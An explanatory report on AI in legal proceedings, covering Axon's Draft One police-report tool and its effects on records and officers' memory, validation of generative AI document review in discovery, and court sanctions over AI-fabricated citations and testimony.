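
Axon has added features to make officers read the draft. The software can insert deliberate errors for them to find, and a department can require officers to write a minimum amount of text themselves. EFF found that at least three times, a bug had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

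Relying on sound causes particular trouble because the software misses a suspect's nod, a knife on the kitchen counter or a smell of alcohol unless someone mentions it. The software can also pick up sounds unrelated to the incident. Techdirt covered a case in Heber City, Utah, where an AI draft described an officer turning into a frog because a film was playing in the background. Nobody would sign that report by mistake, but EFF gives a more worrying example, in which a suspect keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening. The software might write that he agreed with what the officer said, and a tired officer could easily miss the error.

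### What the software kept

EFF reviewed police records and Axon's manuals and found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version, and that the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. The available logs showed that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgment or changed the settings, but not what the software had written or what the officer had edited.

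An Axon product manager told a round table that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon executive compared the draft to a report written in a word processor, where nobody expects the officer to keep every version. The comparison is weak because an officer who writes a sentence at least thought of it, while an officer who keeps a sentence the software wrote may have remembered the event or may only have found the sentence plausible. Without the draft, a lawyer can't tell which sentences the officer wrote.

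Axon (2025) responds to general concerns about accuracy by pointing out that an officer must review and approve every report. This matters because it makes a named person responsible, but the approval doesn't show how carefully the officer read the report.

Some departments could not find their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required each AI-drafted report to name Draft One at the bottom, so it was able to find more than 3,000 with a keyword search.

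### Does it save time, and are the reports any good?

Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer as saying that colleagues at a test agency spent 82 per cent less time on reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the tool saved time for police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from the opening of the template to submission. Reports there had taken about 55 minutes, so an 82 per cent saving would have been about 45 minutes. The researchers found no significant difference in writing time between the groups, and a wider analysis of 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result. They had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, so it could have missed a smaller one.

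Some departments report large time savings. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without, according to KQED. The difference may partly reflect which reports officers chose to write with it, unless they used it for the same kinds of incident as the reports they wrote without it. Officers' impressions are not much help either. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, Adams said that about half of those who used the tool in Manchester believed it had saved them time.

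The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. EFF reports that their deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved. A police chief who sees large time savings should therefore check whether officers are still reading the drafts properly.

In a 2026 study of report quality, Adams and colleagues gave 92 experienced police supervisors 80 reports from a randomised trial without telling them which involved AI. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, notes that 20 of the 80 came from Draft One. The supervisors identified the AI reports no better than chance. They rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They also tended to find the AI reports less complete, but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 per cent.

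The accuracy result is only suggestive. It measures how accurate the reports seemed to readers, not how many errors they contained when checked against the footage. By chance alone, a difference at least that large would arise 3.8 per cent of the time, but the researchers tested six aspects of quality, which makes one such result less surprising. All six came out worse for AI. If each were an independent coin toss, all six would fall the same way about 3 per cent of the time (2 × ½⁶), but they are not really independent, since a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on everything.

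The coin-toss result is harder to dispute, and it matters more for the courts. Many police policies rely on a supervisor to check the report after the officer does. A supervisor who wasn't at the scene and doesn't watch the footage has only the text, and nothing in it shows which passages need checking.

### The officer's memory

Psychologists have found since the 1970s that wrong information received after an event can change a person's memory of it. An AI-drafted police report is an effective way to deliver such information because it arrives soon after the event, reads fluently, and is written in the first person as the officer's own account.

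In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it, which contained errors for some of them, and then took memory tests. The errors significantly impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially among people who identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage both helped. The journal abstract describes these safeguards as largely effective, but the same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as "partial".

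The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there may remember the facts better. But an officer may attend several similar calls in one shift and not testify about any of them for a year, and most will reread the report before they do. If an officer has forgotten the event, a lawyer may be able to read the report to the jury as a "recorded recollection" under Rule 803(5). The officer must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh, and the record must accurately reflect what the officer knew. Prosecutors could argue that signing an AI draft counts as adopting it, and if a court agreed, the jury would hear the software's wording as the officer's memory.

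Supporters see the same process as a benefit. Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant, told the Associated Press (2024) that Draft One had produced a better report than he could have written, in eight seconds. He said it included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing. The recording may well have been right and his memory incomplete, and investigators would want that detail. But if Gilmore later testified to the colour, he would be repeating a colleague's words that he learned from a draft, and the jury might think he had noticed the colour himself. Officers who watch their footage before writing a report without AI run a similar risk.

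Adams, a former police officer, argues that writing is a form of thinking and that people remember less of what they only review. He doesn't expect departments to give up the tools. He suggested on the podcast Just Science that officers make their own notes or dictate an account first, let the software shape it, and then edit every sentence. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said on the same podcast that he fears careless use could lead to an officer saying under cross-examination that the AI wrote the report and "I signed it".

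If an officer records an account before seeing the AI draft, and the department keeps that account, a lawyer can later separate what the officer remembered from what the software supplied. The ACLU's view that the contamination of memory can't be solved even in theory therefore seems too strong. But the officer would have to both record an account and review the draft, which would remove most of the promised time saving.

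### Prosecutors and judges react

Some prosecutors have refused AI-drafted reports. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI help. In its memo, which EFF recounts, the office said it did not fear technology and hoped to rely on such reports in the near future. A 2025 brief from Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of elected prosecutors, is titled *AI-Generated Police Reports: High-tech, low accuracy, big risks*.

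In a two-sentence footnote to a 223-page opinion in November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis wrote that immigration agents in the Chicago area had undermined their credibility by using ChatGPT to write reports on their own use of force. She added that this might explain inaccuracies in the reports, according to Fortune (2025). In one body-camera video, an agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked for a narrative. With so little information, ChatGPT had to fill in most of the story, whereas Draft One at least starts from what people said.

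The opinion contains many examples of reports that video contradicted. ABC7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force* describes one agent's report that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", when the video showed them just standing there. Ellis did not trace that error to ChatGPT, and agents who want to justify themselves can write a false report without AI. But AI makes it harder to establish what happened, because an agent can now blame the software for a false sentence.

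A court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, went further in late 2026, finding no probable cause and releasing a man arrested for drunk driving. The state trooper who arrested him on 29 October alleged that he drove at about 100 miles an hour, smelled of alcohol and showed six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that the officer had used Truleo AI, a rival to Draft One, and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

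The order left prosecutors free to continue the case, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). A lawyer for the state police told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against body-camera footage and that a supervisor must then review the draft.

The ruling can be criticized because probable cause is a low standard and an officer who signs a statement vouches for it no matter who typed it. But at a first hearing, a judge often has only the paperwork, with no witness to question or footage to watch. If a notice discloses AI help without describing it, the judge has reason to doubt the statement but can't resolve that doubt.

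Fenzel's second ruling was milder, although headlines tended to treat the two alike. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, arrested a woman on 12 November after relatives alleged that she had held a knife in front of someone's face, and the officer used Draft One. Fenzel rejected the felony charge because the report lacked facts to support it. According to the narrative, she made no specific threats and did not move towards the alleged victim. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that he found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know how much AI had contributed. This ruling is easier to defend because Fenzel treated unexplained AI use as a weakness in the evidence and still considered the facts.

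On 10 November, between the arrests, the county attorney's office emailed police agencies a model notice. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that ABC15, a Phoenix television station, obtained the email. In the notice, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation. An officer who dictated the facts and had software tidy them could sign that honestly. A Draft One user probably could not, because Draft One writes the first account of the facts itself. If officers paste in the notice regardless of which tool they used, it will sometimes give judges false reassurance.

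### Disclosure laws in Utah and California

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose AI in their reports. Its 2025 law requires a disclaimer on any report that AI wrote in whole or part, and the report's author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California became the second in October 2025, when its governor signed Senate Bill 524, according to The Good Men Project. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors.

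California asks for considerably more than Utah. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, sets out the main duties of police agencies there:

- The report must name each AI program and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- The officer or employee who prepared it must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
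- The agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio went into the report.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by AI". A late amendment, which another of the Legislature's analyses lists alongside a narrower audit trail, provides that a draft is not the officer's official statement. The amendment is fair to officers because, without it, a defence lawyer could attribute to an officer a sentence that the software invented and the officer deleted.

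The requirement to keep the first draft is the most useful part of the law. California's notice alone would leave a judge with Fenzel's difficulty, because "fully or in part" covers everything from a corrected comma to an entire narrative. Comparing the first draft with the final report shows what the officer added, removed or left alone. Draft One, as EFF found it in July 2025, could not have complied because it discarded the draft.

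If the final report matches the first draft, the software may have got everything right, or the officer may never have read the draft. If the draft contains an error, the reader also needs the audio, and preferably the transcript, to find out whether the software misheard a word or misunderstood it. The law requires the agency to identify the footage and keep the first draft of the narrative, but that draft does not include the transcript. Discovery rules determine whether the defence can obtain any of this material.

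Elsewhere, most of the more than 18,000 US police agencies decide for themselves whether and how to use these tools, often without the expertise to judge them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. An agency could adopt California's rule voluntarily at little cost, because a draft is a few pages of text and the agency already stores hours of video.

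## How can anyone check that AI document review found what it should?

The worker's lawyers can see the crane company's emails only through discovery, the stage at which parties must give each other relevant material. They send the company a list of requests, such as "all documents about the condition of the brake". The company's own lawyers then search its files and hand over the responsive documents, meaning those that fall within a request. They may hold back privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice. A large company can have millions of emails, chats and spreadsheets, and its lawyers increasingly use AI to sort them.

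A mistake at this stage is harder to notice than a wrong word in a transcript. If the software rejects an email about the failed inspection, the worker's lawyers never learn that it exists, and the company's lawyers may not know either, because nobody opened it. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a lawyer to certify the response after a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that this has never meant reading every document. The practical check is to read a random sample of the rejected documents and count how many were wrongly rejected.

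### From keywords to written instructions

Lawyers used to search by keyword, and many still start that way. A search for "brake" finds an inspection report that uses the word but misses a foreman's message that "she isn't stopping properly again". *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, dates lawyers' first use of trained classifiers to around 2005. The profession calls this technology-assisted review, or TAR. Lawyers label a set of documents as responsive or not, and the program learns which words tend to appear with each label and scores the rest. In a later version, called continuous active learning, the program keeps giving reviewers the highest-scoring documents and updates the scores as they label them.

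Three rulings by Andrew Peck, a New York magistrate judge, made technology-assisted review (TAR) respectable. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), he declared computer-assisted review "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases", so long as lawyers tested its quality. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he called it "black letter law" that courts will let a producing party use TAR (quoted in Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), he refused to force the city to use TAR, because the party that has to do the search chooses the method.

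Generative AI replaces the labelled examples with written instructions. Lawyers describe the case and define what counts as responsive, much as they would in a memo to junior reviewers, and a language model applies those instructions to each document. Omrani and colleagues had GPT-4 quote the passages that mattered, give reasons for and against, and then score the document. Relativity, a large vendor of review software, sells a similar tool, aiR for Review, which returns a recommendation, quotations and a rationale. Other vendors sell agents that carry out the whole review.

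The explanations make a decision easier to check, but only if somebody looks at the document. Even then, a citation shows only that the software looked at the right document, not that it understood it. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* credits this point to the researcher Maura Grossman.

### Recall, precision and elusion

Lawyers measure a review with the following figures:

- **Recall** is the share of all the relevant documents that the review found.
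- **Precision** is the share of the documents marked relevant that really are relevant.
- **Elusion** is the share of the rejected documents that are relevant after all.

Suppose the crane company has 1,000,000 documents and the AI marks 120,000 as relevant. The company's lawyers check a sample of those and find that 80 per cent are relevant, so about 96,000 of the 120,000 should be relevant. They then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 880,000 rejects and find 20 relevant documents. Elusion is therefore about 1 per cent, and the AI missed roughly 8,800 relevant documents.

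| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marked relevant | 96,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| AI rejected | 8,800 | 871,200 | 880,000 |

recall = 96,000 ÷ (96,000 + 8,800) ≈ 92 per cent

Another random sample of 2,000 might have contained 14 or 27 missed documents instead of 20. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for elusion is about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, or 5,400 to 13,600 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 88 to 95 per cent. That range includes only the error from the reject sample, and the 80 per cent figure is also an estimate.

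Parties argue about sample sizes for this reason. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the plaintiffs proposed a 98 per cent confidence level with a margin of error of 2 points, and the defendants proposed 95 per cent with a margin of 5, according to Sidley. Under the standard formula, those proposals require samples of about 3,400 and 385 documents respectively. With a sample of 385, the crane company's lawyers would probably find about four relevant documents, and could say only that recall was between 80 and 97 per cent.

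The parties in *Tremblay* also disagreed about whether to test for recall or elusion. Recall is the better test because the elusion rate is low whenever relevant documents are rare. If only 1 per cent of a collection is relevant, a program that rejects everything finds nothing but still has an elusion rate of 1 per cent, the same as in the crane example.

### What a good score can hide

Recall gives equal weight to every relevant document. Most of the relevant documents in the crane case will be routine, such as delivery notes and copies of the maintenance schedule, but the outcome may depend on three emails. If the AI had a 92 per cent chance of finding each one independently, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that it missed at least one. The real chance of a miss could be lower if the emails discuss the brake openly, or much higher if people wrote about the fault in slang or avoided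 naming it.

Sampling is unlikely to catch such a miss, since any particular email among the 880,000 rejects has about a 1 in 440 chance of being in the sample. The lawyers should therefore read the 20 missed documents as well as count them. If all 20 are calendar invitations, the review was probably adequate. If one is a mechanic's warning, there may be hundreds more like it. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, notes that in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023) a federal court in Illinois adopted a validation worksheet that covered the importance of the missed documents as well as their number.

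The figure also covers only the documents that reached the AI. Lawyers often run a keyword search first to reduce the volume. If the keywords catch 80 per cent of the relevant documents and the AI finds 92 per cent of those, the two steps together find about 73 per cent. Some kinds of file may never reach the AI. Omrani and colleagues left out image files, for instance, which in the crane case could include a photograph of a handwritten inspection sheet.

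Finally, someone has to decide which documents in the sample are relevant, and lawyers disagree about this a lot. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, measure agreement by dividing the number of documents both reviewers call responsive by the number that at least one of them does. In the studies they cite, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35. Even a single expert who judged the same documents at different times scored only 0.60 to 0.81. A recall of 92 per cent therefore means that the review found 92 per cent of the documents one particular lawyer would have picked.

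### AI against human reviewers and older software

Vendors supplied some of the most impressive early figures. In 2024, Omrani and colleagues, most of whom worked for Relativity, tested GPT-4 on a live lawsuit with 133,638 documents, giving it only the instructions that senior lawyers had written at the start of the review. They estimated its recall at 96 per cent and its precision at 60 per cent. But the senior lawyers who marked the test sample could see the AI's answers and the contract lawyers' decisions while marking, which may have influenced them.

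Syllo (2025), which sells an AI agent for document review, reports average estimated recall of 97.8 per cent and average precision of 79.7 per cent across ten reviews in live litigation. Estimated recall was 100 per cent in four of the ten.

Law firms have run tests too. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared aiR's labels with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's past case. Recall was 89 per cent and precision 85 per cent, but aiR performed less consistently when sorting the documents by issue.

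The most argued-over test is one that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. It ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one, a lawyer wrote prompts and aiR labelled everything. In the other, an older Relativity classifier chose documents for a team of 24 people to read. The legal standard was hard, because a document had to contain evidence about compliance with federal rules and not merely mention opioids. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 without seeing either set of results, and found 73 responsive documents. The table combines figures from Cormack and Grossman with some from Keeling's summary for Relativity's website, *Results Are In*:

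| | aiR | Classifier and human team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (78–94%) | 64.4% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and found that the comparison was uneven. In the human review, a document counted only if the classifier selected it and a contract lawyer then agreed, whereas aiR's selections counted without a lawyer's agreement. The classifier had selected 97 per cent of the documents that the expert wanted, but the contract lawyers then rejected about a third of them. When Cormack and Grossman applied the contract lawyers' decisions to aiR's selections as well, aiR's recall fell to 59.5 per cent, slightly below the older tool's 64 per cent.

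Without the contract lawyers, the classifier's recall was 97 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for aiR, but the classifier reached that figure by selecting about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two tools are comparable. They also found that their own decade-old method did as well as aiR after training on only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions.

aiR still saves labour. At the human team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, far less than 1,123 hours but more than the 18 that aiR needed. It is unclear whether aiR is also cheaper, because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for use beyond the subscription's allowance.

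The low precision also matters. About seven in ten of the documents aiR selected were not responsive. If the producing party hands them over unread, it gives away material it had no duty to disclose, and the other side has to search through it. Keeling argues that selecting more documents can be worth the extra reading when a lot is at stake, and that precision tends to be low when few documents are responsive, as was the case here (7.3 per cent). Cormack and Grossman are not persuaded. In 2009 tests on collections where typically only 0.6 per cent of documents were relevant, older methods achieved a precision of 67 to 88 per cent.

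The most useful result for anyone judging a review from outside is that the human team's own quality check overstated recall. The team's standard check, which sampled the documents it had set aside, put recall at 100 per cent, while the random sample of the whole collection put it at 64 per cent. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the mistake went back into the classifier as training data, and the standard check could not detect it. A party that reports a recall of 100 per cent should therefore have to say which documents it sampled. The sample needs to include documents that people rejected as well as those that the software rejected.

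The expert could be wrong too. After he had finished, Redgrave showed him aiR's reasoning on 151 documents that aiR had selected and he had rejected. He changed ten to responsive and, by Cameron's account, six more to borderline. Keeling presents this as AI helping an expert catch his own mistakes. Cameron answers that the expert may simply have been persuaded, since no second expert checked the changes and nobody tested whether reading the AI's reasoning could also lead him to reverse a correct decision. Both explanations fit the data, which is a good reason to have someone label the validation sample without seeing the AI's reasoning.

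### Changing the prompt or the model

Two lawyers who word the same request differently can get different documents. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 search researchers and 15 language models to write prompts for the same relevance tasks, and tested the 72 usable prompts on three models. They scored agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On yes-or-no decisions with GPT-4o, the language models' prompts averaged 0.43, while the search researchers' prompts averaged 0.27 and varied much more.

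Those models are old, and newer ones seem steadier. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only how politely the surrounding text addressed the model. Most of the eight models changed little. DeepSeek V4 Flash became stricter when the prompt was either rude or very deferential, and one extremely polite wording cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human labels from 0.45 to 0.27, although two similar wordings did not. Both studies used short passages from web-search tests, so the size of the effect in a lawsuit could be quite different. But a model that becomes even slightly stricter will reject more borderline documents, and people wouldn't expect that change from reading the prompt.

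A vendor can also change the model during a review that lasts for months. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo while Omrani and colleagues were running their study, and they tested both versions. A law firm in the middle of a case might not notice such a change. If it drew its validation sample in March and the model changed in April, the sample would not measure the AI's accuracy on documents it labelled in May. Lawyers can guard against this by fixing the model version for the whole review, if the vendor allows it. Otherwise, they can keep a few hundred documents they have already labelled and run them through the model again after every change to the prompt or model.

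### How much must the producing party reveal?

Suppose the crane company says that its review went well but gives no figures. American courts generally assume that the producing party knows best how to search its own files, and they won't interfere unless the other side shows that something went wrong. That is hard for the worker's lawyers to show, because the best evidence of a problem is among the rejected documents, which only the company can see.

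In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents. It disclosed that the AI review tool aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness and that people would check samples. The plaintiffs asked the court to order LinkedIn to run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees concerned, without filtering by keyword first, and to disclose figures such as its elusion estimates.

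Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. She found that running aiR on several terabytes of files would cost too much for what it might add, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that any particular search string was too narrow. She treated the demand for figures as "discovery on discovery", which courts disfavour unless a party identifies a specific deficiency in what it received. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the result and describes generative AI as just another tool for an established process.

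Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, and his colleague Reema Holz call *Schulte* the first federal ruling to accept generative AI's final decisions on responsiveness. It is weak authority for that, because the plaintiffs never objected to aiR making those decisions. Beeler was also applying an existing discovery order, which required LinkedIn to disclose little more than its use of TAR. Her reasoning on cost is convincing for the terabytes of extra files, but less so for the elusion estimates, which cost almost nothing to share if a company has already calculated them. DLA Piper (2026) itself advises that such measurements remain an important part of a defensible review, even when the opponent can't obtain them.

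Two days later, another magistrate judge in the same federal district gave the requesting party more. In *FTC v. Uber*, the Federal Trade Commission thought Uber was handing over suspiciously few documents. Uber's reviewers were marking only about 10 per cent of the documents as responsive, which Uber attributed to its broad search terms. Judge Thomas Hixson observed that nobody could settle the point without data, and ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive when they first trained the classifier, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He declined to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 per cent because the production deadline was 11 days away.

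A sample of 300 documents can be read in a day or two. If Uber's reviewers had wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the documents, the FTC would expect to find about 15 mistakes in the sample. If it found none, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was no more than about 1 per cent. Uber was using a trained classifier, however, and aiR has no training documents to inspect, so the nearest equivalent would be a sample of the documents it rejected.

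*Schulte* and *Uber* conflict less than they seem to, because the FTC had a suspiciously low figure, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs relied mainly on the size of the document collection. A requesting party without access to the documents the review rejected can still look for gaps, such as a reply whose original email is missing, or a message produced by a third party but not by the company.

It can also ask for more at the start of the case, when the parties negotiate a protocol for handling electronic documents. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports that in *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation* (July 2026), Judge John Bates allowed TAR only under a protocol agreed in advance and required validation because discovery would otherwise be "a black box". Companies can benefit from such checks too. In 2025, a federal court let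 Uber audit how lawyers for passengers suing over sexual assaults had judged the relevance of their clients' social media posts, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

The most detailed protocol so far comes from *James v. Cerebras* (July 2026), where the parties agreed on the terms and a magistrate judge approved them. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists what a party that uses AI for review must do:

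- It must identify each AI model, its version and where it runs.
- It must explain how it chose the documents that go to the AI, including any earlier filtering, and list the file types it left out.
- It must disclose every prompt, and send a marked-up copy of any change within three business days.
- It must sample the rejected documents at a 95 per cent confidence level with a 2-point margin, which normally means about 2,400 documents. The parties expect elusion of no more than 3 per cent.

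The lawyer and podcaster Kelly Twigger said she would never have agreed to any of this. Many lawyers regard their prompts as confidential work product, and courts have not settled whether an opponent can demand them.

A review can meet the 3 per cent ceiling on elusion and still miss a large share of the responsive documents. In the crane example, the ceiling would allow 26,400 missed documents and a recall of about 78 per cent. The human team in the Redgrave study missed more than a third of the responsive documents, even though its elusion rate was just under 3 per cent. A protocol would protect the requesting party better if it also set a minimum for recall, as estimated from a random sample of the whole collection.

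English practice is more cautious about letting AI decide alone. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal accepted AI review as a supplement to human review, subject to rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex.

### Privileged documents and clawback

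Before handing over any documents, the company's lawyers also have to remove the privileged ones. This is harder to automate because privilege often depends on facts outside the document. An email from Dana to "Sam" about the brake may be privileged if Sam is the company's lawyer and Dana wanted legal advice, but not if Sam is an engineer. If Dana later forwarded the email to the crane's manufacturer, the company may have lost the privilege, and the original email would not show that.

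Technology-assisted review has worked less well for finding privileged documents than for finding responsive ones, and many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026). Relativity and others now sell generative AI tools for privilege review. These tools can use context that a word-based classifier would miss, but they still need an accurate list of the lawyers.

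If the AI wrongly treats a document as privileged, the worker's lawyers may see only its entry in a list of withheld documents. They can challenge the entry, but they have to do so without reading the document. Over-withholding is a concern whether people or AI sort the documents. In July 2026, a federal judge said that Amazon's privilege review in an FTC case raised "serious questions" and let the agency seek a new review (Wilts, 2026, *Amazon privilege review in FTC case raises 'serious questions,' US judge says*).

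If the AI misses a privileged document, the opponent may read the company's legal advice. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive the privilege if the company took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The parties could then argue about whether relying on the AI was reasonable, and the company might have to explain how it tested the tool.

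A court order under Rule 502(d) can avoid that argument by providing that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege or work-product protection, either in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. The company can then claw a document back without proving that it was careful. The parties in *Cerebras* included such a clause. This protection is valuable to a company that uses AI to screen a million documents, and it is easy to request.

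The other side has reason to object, because the order also reduces the incentive to be careful. In the class action settlement case, the plaintiffs objected to a broad 502(d) order and Bates refused to grant it. He worried that a party might claw back a document long after its opponent had relied on it in a motion or a deposition. He kept the reasonableness test of Rule 502(b), which he described as flexible enough to account for the number of documents, the time available and the use of screening tools. Even the broadest order only works once somebody notices the mistake, and the worker's lawyers will still know what they have read.

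## What have courts done about filings that contain AI fabrications?

Once the worker's lawyers have the crane company's documents, they file a brief that sets out the law and the facts they rely on. They attach exhibits and declarations (written statements that witnesses sign under penalty of perjury). If an AI agent drafts the brief, it may invent a court decision or a line of testimony. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations.

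Most court rulings on hallucinations concern invented law, which is not evidence. But a lawyer who signs a brief has a duty to check the facts in it as well as the law. Invented facts can be harder to catch because checking what a witness said requires access to the case file, while anyone can look up a published decision.

### How false material gets into a filing

A chatbot writes a citation much as Whisper writes a transcript, one probable piece at a time, so it can join two plausible party names to a volume and page number that belong to a different case or to none. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe five kinds of error from American filings:

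- a case that does not exist
- a case name attached to the reference for a different case
- a wrong page number
- a quotation that does not appear in the case
- a real case that does not support the point

One plaintiff's motion contained a false quotation about the courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct and attributed it to *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court's leading decision on that power.

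Liu and colleagues also gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that was invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. OpenAI has released newer models since. If the errors were independent, an unchecked brief with 20 citations would have about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one such error at the lowest rate, and about a 74 per cent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

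Legal research products are designed to prevent fabrications by first searching a database of real decisions, then having the model answer from the passages found. The search may still return a decision from the wrong state or one that a higher court has overturned. The model may also present a losing party's argument as the judge's view, or add a case from its training data. In 2024 tests, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from leading products, counting false statements about real cases as well as invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) repeats this figure.

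A newer test by Harvey, a legal AI company, covered whole briefs. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cases they cited were real, so checking that each case exists would not have caught these errors.

Specialist legal tools still appear in rulings about invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of such rulings. Its entries for late April 2026 include two lawyers who each had to pay $2,500 after using LexisNexis products, one of them for seven invented cases. However, lawyers in trouble have some reason to blame a respected product.

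The person who signs a brief may not have read the cases it cites. In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), a lawyer in New Mexico hired a freelancer to draft a response and filed it without reading the cited cases. A magistrate judge fined him $1,500 and ordered him to report himself to two state disciplinary boards, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

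A fabricated decision can also spread after someone exposes it. UNC Law Library recounts that when a New York judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to a 2023 ruling as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text into their databases. They removed it within days. In *Payne v. State* (May 2026), Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having relied on fabricated case law.

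### Invented testimony and expert sources

In September 2026 New Mexico's supreme court fined defence lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 after his brief in a murder appeal included made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. The court also held him in contempt and said it would refer him for discipline. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

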